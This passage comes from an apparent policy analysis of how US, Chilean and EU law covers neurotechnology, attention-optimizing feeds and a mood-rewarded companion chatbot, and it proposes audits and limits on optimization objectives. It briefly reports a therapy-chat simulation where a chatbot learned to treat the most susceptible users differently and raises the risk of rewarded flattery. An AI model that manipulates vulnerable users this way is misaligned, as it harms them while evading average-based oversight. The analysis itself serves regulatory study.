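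The definition also covers only media that users generate or share. A headset app that showed its own films would not have an addictive feed, though it could still be liable for autoplay if it met the law's definition of a platform.

Penalties are up to $25,000 per affected minor for a negligent violation and $50,000 for a knowing one. The $50,000 maximum is 100 times the maximum for a violation of AB 1883. Only the attorney general or a local public prosecutor can sue. An older California law restricted addictive feeds for minors unless their parents consented. AB 1709 has no such exception for children under 16.

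Common Sense Media, which co-sponsored AB 1709, says in its *Statement on Passage of AB 1709* (2026) that social media companies engineered their products to hook children. In an analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee says the companies' motive is profit, because more engagement means more advertising.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposed the bill even after amendments. It argued in July 2026 that the bill was still a ban on social media for young people and threatened the privacy and free speech of everyone in California. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which helped negotiate the amendments, says the bill began as a complete ban but now lets minors keep using platforms that remove the addictive features (EPIC, 2026). The enacted text supports EPIC on access, but the concern about age checks remains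 because checking who is under 16 also affects adults.

The industry's main legal argument is that choosing what to show people is a form of speech. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, made this argument against California's older law. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of that law stand but left room for individual companies to argue that their own feeds are expressive. A feed that responds only to a viewer's pulse seems unlikely to qualify, because nobody at the company is expressing anything through what it shows. No court has decided that question.

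### Europe's rules for platforms

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Unlike the AI Act's ban, it doesn't require significant harm. However, it excludes practices already covered by EU consumer or data-protection law, which considerably narrows its scope. It also mainly concerns interfaces, such as a cancel button that is hard to find. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it considered the platform's blue checkmarks deceptive.

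Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their interests. If such a platform ranked videos by the user's pulse, it would also have to offer a feed that didn't use pulse data.

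Users have to choose a feed without profiling, and platforms can make that inconvenient. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram an easy way to select such a feed, and to stop switching them back to the default. Meta objected that the Commission and EU regulators should handle the issue, because separate national rulings would undermine a common European system. The worry about consistency is reasonable, but the right belongs to users, and it would be of little use to them if they had to wait for EU regulators to enforce it.

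Even a perfect switch would not stop every harmful feed. For example, the two-state feed that always agitates needs no information about the viewer. It might satisfy Article 38 and fall outside AB 1709's definition of an addictive feed, because both rules depend on the use of personal information.

The DSA's rules on systemic risk go further. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess how their recommenders affect users' mental well-being, among other things, and to reduce serious risks. A regulator could use these articles to question what a feed is trained to maximize. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the DSA through addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and its personalized recommender. TikTok rejected the finding. These duties suit the problem better than a ban on one kind of signal, but they don't apply to headset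 or earbud makers that don't run a very large platform.

### Nonbinding standards

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025, addresses influence more directly than most of the binding laws. It advises against non-therapeutic use of neurotechnology on children and young people because their brains are still developing. It calls for stricter rules on products that may influence behavior or encourage addiction, and for explicit consent and clear information. Its more than 100 recommendations also cover marketing, including the still speculative possibility of companies advertising to people subliminally while they dream.

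Sleep earbuds already choose sounds for sleeping customers, which makes that last concern a little less remote. UNESCO can ask governments to report on what they have done about the Recommendation, but it can't fine a company or order it to change a product. The UN Secretary-General's 2026 report to the General Assembly (A/81/351) isn't binding either.

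## Testing the rules on four systems, and proposals to close the gaps

This section applies the laws of the American states, Chile and the EU to four imaginary products to see how far those laws reach. Each product is close to something that companies sell or researchers have built, and the users are all adults at home.

- An earbud records EEG and plays timed noise. Its owner pressed a button marked "deeper sleep", and the software adjusts the sound to produce more slow waves.
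- A video service shows clips that its users upload. With the viewer's consent, a wristband sends it pulse and muscle signals, which it uses to judge when attention is slipping. It learns to pick the clips that keep people watching longest.
- A companion chatbot talks aloud. Software scores how positive the user's voice sounds, and training rewards the chatbot for raising the score.
- A sensorless platform measures nobody. It runs candidate videos through an encoding model such as TRIBE v2 and shows everyone the ones with the highest predicted brain response.

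The video service and the sensorless platform each have 50 million monthly users in the EU. The earbud uses the signal as a target, the video service uses it as context, and the companion uses it as a reward. The sensorless platform uses a prediction instead of a signal.

No court has ruled on a product that does what any of these four systems does. The entries marked "ruled" extend the Chilean Supreme Court's decision against Emotiv, and the others are legal analysis that a court could reject. The American rows cover only the five state acts on neural data.

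| System | Law | Signal covered? | Does consent settle it? | Objective limited? | Change in inner state regulated? | Who can enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earbud | US states | Yes in California and Connecticut; doubtful in Colorado and Montana | Mostly | No | No | State authorities |
| Earbud | Chile | Yes (ruled) | Not by accepting general terms (ruled, for research) | Not yet | In principle | The user, in court (ruled) |
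| Earbud | EU | Yes, probably as health data | Mostly | Only by the manipulation ban | Only if it distorts a decision and risks significant harm | Data and AI authorities; the user, over data |
| Video service | US states | Muscle signal perhaps, in Colorado and California; pulse no | Yes, where the law requires it | No | No | State authorities |
| Video service | Chile | Probably not as brain activity | For the data, probably | Not yet | In principle | The user, in court |
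| Video service | EU | Yes | No | Partly, by platform risk duties | Partly, as a risk to mental well-being | The Commission; data and AI authorities; the user, over data |
| Companion | US states | Not as neural data | The acts don't require it | No | No | Nobody, under these acts |
| Companion | Chile | Probably not as brain activity | For the data, probably | Not yet | In principle | The user, in court |
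| Companion | EU | Yes | No | Only by the manipulation ban | Only if it distorts a decision and risks significant harm | Data and AI authorities; the user, over data |
| Sensorless platform | US states | No | Nothing to consent to | No | No | Nobody, under these acts |
| Sensorless platform | Chile | No | Nothing to consent to | Not yet | In principle | The user, in court |
| Sensorless platform | EU | No, but some rules need no signal | Nothing to consent to | Partly, by platform risk duties | Partly, as a risk to mental well-being | The Commission; AI authorities |

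The state acts regulate the earbud most strictly, though it is the only product whose user chose the goal, and they don't cover the sensorless platform at all. This makes some sense, because the earbud's maker holds recordings that it could lose or sell, while the platform holds none. But to protect people against influence, the rules should be stricter for products whose users did not choose the goal.

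The European answers depend less on which sensor is used, mainly because general data-protection law covers most information about an identifiable person. *Neurodata the new epicenter of data protection*, published by Tech Policy Press, says many requirements of such laws are likely to apply to consumer neurotechnology around the world, with the United States as the notable exception. It leaves open whether the rights in those laws are enough.

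### Consent from a sleeping customer

Magee, Ienca and Farahany want consent to be dynamic, so that people can change their choices in real time. A person in deep sleep can't do that, so her consent at bedtime has to cover everything the software tries before morning. But an optimizing earbud may try things that nobody at the company listed in advance.

The company could instead ask her to agree to limits, such as a maximum volume and no change of goal without a new request. Her consent would then almost be enough, since she chose the goal and can judge during the day whether she feels rested. None of the state acts requires such limits.

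In the EU, the answer may depend on which mode she selects. Magee and colleagues read the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as treating brain data as personal if it can single someone out, but as sensitive only if it relates to a listed category such as health. Sleep quality probably relates to one of those categories, but a reading of focus may not. Switching the earbuds from "sleep" to "focus" could therefore weaken the legal protection for recordings from the same electrodes.

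The Chilean entries marked "ruled" are less firm than they look. The Supreme Court ruled on stored recordings and consent to research, not on a device that acts on its wearer, and under Chile's civil code a judgment binds only the parties. Another judge could treat an earbud's nightly tuning as ordinary service rather than research.

### Viewing time, with or without the wristband

Valid consent gives the video service a legal basis for using the wristband data in Europe. But the GDPR also requires companies to process data fairly, and a regulator could argue that using someone's pulse to stop them from leaving is unfair even if they agreed to it.

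The Digital Services Act's duties on systemic risk apply even when users signed up willingly. They also apply when a platform uses no body sensor, as the Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok show.

It is less clear whether the service has to tell viewers that it uses emotion recognition. Magee and colleagues read the AI Act's extra protections as covering emotions but not cognitive states, which would exclude an estimate of attention. But the Commission included boredom and students' attention when it interpreted the ban on emotion recognition at work and in school. If it took the same view here, the service would have to notify its viewers.

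If Colorado's act covered the muscle signal and every viewer refused consent, the service could drop the wristband and learn from pauses and skips instead. It could keep the same objective, because the act doesn't limit what the service optimizes for. It might perform almost as well, since EEG only slightly improved the video recommenders in *EEG-SVRec*.

### A companion that makes people sound happy

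The companion chatbot is the clearest case of a system that a company rewards for changing a user's inner state, and most people want that change. Under the AI Act, voice data counts as biometric, so the company would have to disclose the emotion recognition. The manipulation ban would apply only if the chatbot distorted users' decisions and was reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

A good average could hide that harm. Suppose 98 of every 100 users gain 5 points on a 100-point mood scale, while the other two become dependent on the companion and lose 50. The average change is (98 × 5 − 2 × 50)/100 = +3.9 points, so an auditor who checked only the average would approve the companion. In the therapy-chat simulation, the chatbot learned to treat the most susceptible 2% of users differently, so the auditor would need to look for such a group.

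American neural-data acts don't cover the companion because its signal is a voice. Other laws might cover it. SB 243, a 2025 California law on companion chatbots, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets people sue over violations that injure them, but it doesn't restrict what a company rewards its chatbot for.

Davis Wright Tremaine also points to Washington's My Health My Data Act, a health-privacy law that lets individuals sue. The act would probably cover the mood scores if the company sold its companion as a mental-health aid. But the act mainly requires consent, so a user who had properly agreed to the scoring would have little basis for a claim.

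### Optimizing without a sensor

The sensorless platform collects nothing from its viewers' brains, so four of the state acts don't cover it. Vermont's right against manipulation of brain activity seems to fit better, since a platform that picks videos for their predicted brain response is trying to manipulate that activity. In a sense, though, every film director does the same, and the act puts no duty on either directors or the platform.

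Chilean law gives a viewer more protection. The constitution requires technological development to respect people's psychic integrity, whether or not anyone records their brain activity, and an individual can go to court when someone threatens that right. The viewer would still have to show a threat, and the Emotiv ruling gives little guidance on what counts as one.

In Europe, the platform is large enough to fall under the duties on systemic risk. The option it must offer, a feed without profiling, wouldn't help, because the platform already shows everyone the same videos without profiling anyone.

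A violation of the manipulation ban could be hard to prove even if the company's aim is clear. The ban covers techniques with the objective or the effect of distorting behavior, and a regulator might find internal documents that show the objective. But the regulator would also need evidence that significant harm was likely, and the method may be ineffective. The original TRIBE's predictions did not even forecast which moments of a video people replay.

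The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about how much these models can teach them about how brains work. A regulator doesn't need to resolve that dispute, because the legal question is whether videos chosen by the model affect viewers differently from other videos. An experiment could answer that without a brain scanner.

### Regulating use, or widening the data

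José Muñoz, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, proposes that the law focus on how people use brain data rather than where it comes from. Muñoz's essay in The Transmitter, *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026), addresses neuroscientists in particular. States define brain data differently, which makes it harder to collect and share for research. Muñoz argues that rules based on use would protect both basic researchers and the people whose data they use.

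Muñoz also contributed to a brief supporting Girardi against Emotiv. The case fits the argument because what Emotiv might later do with the recordings mattered more than the electrodes.

Victory reaches a similar view from the statutes, warning that a special category for neural data encourages people to think of the nervous system as unlike any other source of information and to exaggerate what sensors can read. Victory advises lawmakers to be clear about which uses or outcomes concern them.

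A rule on use could treat the wristband and the skip button alike, for example by forbidding companies to use any estimate of a person's attention to prolong a session. That would stop the video service from doing so, whichever signal it relied on. But a rule that governed only uses of a viewer's neural data would not cover the companion or the sensorless platform.

A company's use of recordings is much harder to observe than its sensors. Anyone can buy a headset and confirm that it records EEG, but the company uses the recordings on its own servers and chooses how to describe that use. Rules on use are easier to enforce when they apply in a setting that outsiders can recognize, such as a workplace.

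Even in California, the wording of the law is contested. *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (Johnson, 2026) describes companies, lawmakers and unions in the state fighting over how others may use people's brain data. The state's workplace surveillance law became much narrower before it passed.

The 2024 proposal on cognitive biometrics would keep the structure of privacy law but extend its protection to any neural or biosensor data that could reveal a mental state. Magee, Ienca and Farahany reviewed the privacy policies of 17 brands of brain-computer interfaces, extended-reality headsets and fitness wearables. All the brain-interface and fitness companies collected such data in at least some circumstances. Most companies described their purposes broadly, and HTC's included "to understand you and your preferences". Samsung and WHOOP indicated they might use biometric data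 for marketing.

The paper proposes a "privacy floor" with four parts: informed consent, data minimization with a limited purpose, rights over one's data, and security. It cites a survey of 23 jurisdictions, of which 17 already had the consent rule, 22 had minimization, 22 had data rights, and all 23 had security requirements. In many places, legislators could therefore adopt the proposal by amending a definition.

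One part of the proposal by Magee and colleagues would keep special protection in place after a company removes names from the data or pools it, and add stricter controls on reusing it. This goes well beyond current law, under which companies can train on anonymous recordings with few restrictions.

The law's breadth is an obvious problem, because almost any camera or microphone can supply data that reveals something about a mental state. A strict version might require separate consent for several ordinary uses of a video call. The paper responds that laws on identification face similar ambiguity and that regulators can issue guidelines, which is a reasonable answer for borderline sensors.

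However, it doesn't address what a system optimizes for. The video service could process raw signals on the user's own device, as the paper recommends, and obtain consent for every signal, but still maximize viewing time.

Pintarelli and Oxley also favor rules that apply to every technology. Oxley runs Synchron, a neurotechnology company that could gain from a law that didn't single out neural data, but the argument is sound enough without his support.

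### A right to one's own mind

Wrye Sententia and Richard Glen Boire, who founded the Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics, coined the term "cognitive liberty". It means that others may not alter a person's mind without authority and may not stop a person from altering their own mind.

The argument for such a right is that privacy protections wouldn't stop a headset from agitating its wearer if every recording stayed on the device, so the law needs a right that covers the alteration itself. The second half of the right also matters because it protects the earbud's owner, who wants her brain activity changed.

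Farahany has argued for cognitive liberty as a fundamental human right. Her version, as summarized by Davis Wright Tremaine, includes freedom from interference, manipulation or coercion by others. It would therefore cover all four products, including the platform without sensors, which no proposal about a viewer's data can cover.

The objection that existing rights are enough applies to cognitive liberty too. According to *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, reports from United Nations, European Parliament and Council of Europe bodies have found no evident need for new neurorights. The study adds that even the Neurorights Foundation has removed its call for new human rights from its website.

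A harder problem is that the right includes no test for distinguishing manipulation from help. If the difference depends on whether the user agreed, the right relies on consent and has all its weaknesses. Otherwise, judges would have to work out what the difference depends on.

Casey Hardison relied on the second half in an English court, where he argued that cognitive liberty protected him from prosecution for making psychedelic drugs. The court disagreed, and he received a 20-year sentence. A legislature that adopted the right in full would have to decide whether to change its drug laws.

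A narrower version might be more workable. The legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel propose making it a crime to severely interfere with someone's mental integrity by undermining their control or exploiting an existing weakness. Bublitz is also a leading critic of neurorights, so one can reject new rights and still want the law to punish serious manipulation. The offense would suit an AI companion that exploited its loneliest users better than a video service that wasted its users' time. Prosecutors would still have to show which person was responsible for what the software had learned.

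### A duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers have to act in the interests of their patients and clients, whatever the contract says. The law imposes these fiduciary duties when one party has discretion over something important to another, who can't reasonably monitor what is happening. A company whose earbuds operate while a customer sleeps fits that description well.

Jack Balkin has proposed treating digital companies that collect and use people's data as "information fiduciaries", with duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the duty of loyalty would forbid companies to manipulate users or design systems that create conflicts of interest, which in Balkin's view includes promoting addictive behavior. Of all the proposals, this comes closest to limiting what a system may optimize for. A company couldn't escape the duty by obtaining users' consent, and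 users might be able to sue.

The earbud's maker could easily meet the duty of loyalty as long as the software optimized for sleep. The video service would have difficulty, because maximizing viewing time benefits the company whether or not it benefits the viewer. The companion's maker would have to show that sounding happier was good for its users. The duty might not cover the sensorless platform, since it holds no information about its viewers.

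Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in 2019 that the model can't work because a technology company's duties to its users would conflict irreconcilably with its duties to its shareholders. A partial answer, which seems right as a matter of company law, is that directors must obey the law before they pursue profit, and a statute could require loyalty to users. But the objection still has economic force, because a service that earns its money from attention couldn't be loyal in Balkin's sense without changing its business. Judges may hesitate to order such a change under a word as general as "loyalty".

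Two variations try to make the duty more concrete. Katharina Pistor would treat the people who produce data as co-owners of the pooled dataset, with the companies as their agents. Earbud owners might then have a say in what the company trained on data recorded from them at night. Benthall and Shekman propose that an AI system in a fiduciary role should identify the people it serves, assess their best interests and act on them. Assessing those interests is the difficult step. Bob, for example, came to love conspiracy videos after watching one, so the assessment would depend on whether he was consulted before or after he watched it.

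### The European and OECD papers of 2026

In September 2026 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, a statement on neurotechnology combined with AI. The group argues that governments should look past individual devices to the "infrastructures" behind them, meaning the hardware, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business practices through which companies collect and reuse brain data. It says that governing these is a different challenge from protecting individuals' data, partly because such systems can adapt to people and shape cognition through continuous feedback loops.

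This approach could include the sensorless platform, whose model was built from recordings of volunteers in scanners. Developers of similar models also reuse recordings that clinical researchers collected decades ago for other purposes. A rule could apply when a developer builds or releases such a model, before anyone uses it to choose videos. For instance, researchers running scanning studies could ask volunteers whether their data may be used to help optimize entertainment or advertising.

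The recommendations are more conventional than the diagnosis. ERA Portal Austria lists five: stronger protection for brain data and the inferences drawn from it, responsible development of brain models, rights against disproportionate control in consequential contexts, more public capacity to govern these systems, and a review of existing EU law. The first relies again on data protection, and a video feed may not count as a "consequential context" under the third.

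Regulating a whole infrastructure also risks leaving no particular party responsible. If a headband maker, a cloud provider and an app developer each supply part of a loop, the law must specify which of them is responsible for the loop's objective. The group cautions that many of the capabilities remain unevenly developed, and it asks for measures proportionate to present and plausible future capabilities.

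The OECD's October paper, produced by two of its policy groups, draws on a study of practices at 16 neurotechnology firms in six countries. LaCasse reports that OECD analyst Christina Michelakaki said a single set of rules for everyone was unlikely to work and that governance should depend on context, purpose and risk. The paper's five recommendations include clearer legal classification of brain data, common technical standards and better international cooperation.

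Jared Genser, outside general counsel to the Neurorights Foundation, also noticed that the firms reported dealing with medical-device regulators, but almost none reported contact with data-protection authorities. In Chile, the medical regulator decided that Emotiv's headset was outside its authority. In other countries too, a consumer product could easily end up overseen by neither kind of agency.

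"Risk-based, context-specific" governance is flexible, but it doesn't tell a company whether it may reward a chatbot when a user's voice sounds happy. Genser would begin by treating neural data and inferences from it as sensitive, which is cruder but gives a company a definite rule to follow. The British regulator plans to put guidance on brain data out for consultation in early 2027. Michelakaki acknowledged that adaptive AI systems face legal uncertainty, and a rule on objectives would matter most for those systems.

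### What a rule on objectives would need

None of these proposals specifies how a regulator would find out what a system is trying to raise or lower. A law could require companies to disclose the reward, keep logs and test the effects on users, and could forbid some targets outright. These requirements differ a good deal in how well anyone could check them now:

| Requirement | What a company would provide | Can anyone check it today? |
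|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of the reward | The formula or model that scores the system, and the figures managers use to choose between versions | Yes, with access to code and records |
| Logs | What each version inferred, did and scored | Yes, at some cost to privacy |
| Audit of short-term effects | A randomized comparison with the optimization switched off | Yes, if the product has enough users |
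| Audit of lasting preference shifts | The same comparison over months, with questions after it ends | In part; it takes time and an agreed baseline |
| Ban on a named target | Evidence that no reward uses it | Yes for direct use; not reliably for proxies |
| Ban on manipulation in general | A test that separates it from help | No |

EU law already contains parts of the first two. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest platforms must undergo yearly independent audits. The AI Act goes further for high-risk systems by requiring their technical documents to describe what the system is "designed to optimise for". That duty will apply to emotion recognition systems, including the companion, from December 2027. The company must make those documents available to authorities but not to customers.

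A one-line disclosure would be enough for the video service, whose reward is minutes watched. An auditor would learn little from such a disclosure about the companion, because its score comes from a neural network that analyzes voices. The auditor would need to run that network on test recordings to see whether users scored higher just after flattery than just after useful advice.

Disclosure also has to cover how managers choose between versions, because that choice is part of the objective even though it isn't in the training code.

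Companies will object that rewards are trade secrets and that publishing them would help spammers exploit the system. These are fair reasons to show the details to a regulator in confidence, but weaker reasons not to tell customers, in a sentence, what the product is trained to increase.

Logging conflicts with privacy. To show how the companion responded to sad users, the company would have to keep records of when they sounded sad, which privacy law encourages it to delete. It could reduce the harm to privacy by logging only a sample of volunteers, or by having devices send totals instead of individual readings.

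### How large an audit has to be

The most direct test of influence is to switch the optimization off for randomly chosen users and compare the groups. For two equal groups, a standard rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each:

n ≈ 16/d²

Here d is the size of the effect in standard deviations, and n is the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people per group. An effect of 0.02, the largest in Facebook's experiment on emotional contagion, takes about 40,000.

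The video service could easily find 80,000 viewers for the larger test. An earbud company with 2,000 customers could put at most 1,000 in each group, so it could reliably detect only effects above about 0.13, even if everyone answered the questions. A law that required the same audit of both would burden the small company and yield less information from it.

Studying susceptible users requires even more participants. If 2% of the companion's users are at risk, finding 400 of them for each group means enrolling 20,000 people per group, and the auditor needs a way to identify those at risk. People made miserable by the product may also stop using it and drop out of the study, so the auditor would have to survey those who left.

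This method would work for the sensorless platform too. An auditor could show some viewers the videos the model ranked highest and others a random selection, then ask both groups how they felt and what they wanted to watch next. Checking whether the videos produced the predicted brain response would still require a scanner, but lawmakers have little reason to care about that response unless it affects the viewer.

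Lasting changes in preference are harder to audit, because the study would take months and someone has to choose the baseline. The same video service could look harmless compared with a feed that picks videos at random, but harmful compared with an evening without videos.

### Which targets to forbid

A ban on named targets looks simpler. Legislators could forbid companies from rewarding a system for raising distress, arousal or signs of dependence. An inspector could check the training code for those targets, so direct violations would be fairly easy to find.

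Proxies would be the main loophole in a ban on certain optimization targets. A feed rewarded only for comments may still learn to agitate people if that makes them comment more, so the ban would also need audits of systems' effects. It would need exceptions too, because horror fans want some distress and a running coach is supposed to raise the runner's pulse.

A rule could allow only the user to choose an inner state as a target. The earbud would pass if the company explained which brain pattern it counted as deep sleep. The companion would fail until its users had a real choice over whether it tried to cheer them up, and perhaps an easy way to tell it to stop.

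The video service would also pass, which shows how much the outcome depends on the drafting. It optimizes for viewing time, which is a behavior, and uses the viewer's attention only as context. Limiting it would require a separate rule on time spent, like those Connecticut and California have for minors. Adults would resent some versions of that rule, since many want to keep watching.

To cover the sensorless platform, the drafters would have to extend the ban from "measured" targets to those "measured or predicted". Otherwise a company could avoid the rule by taking the sensor off the customer and scanning a few volunteers instead.
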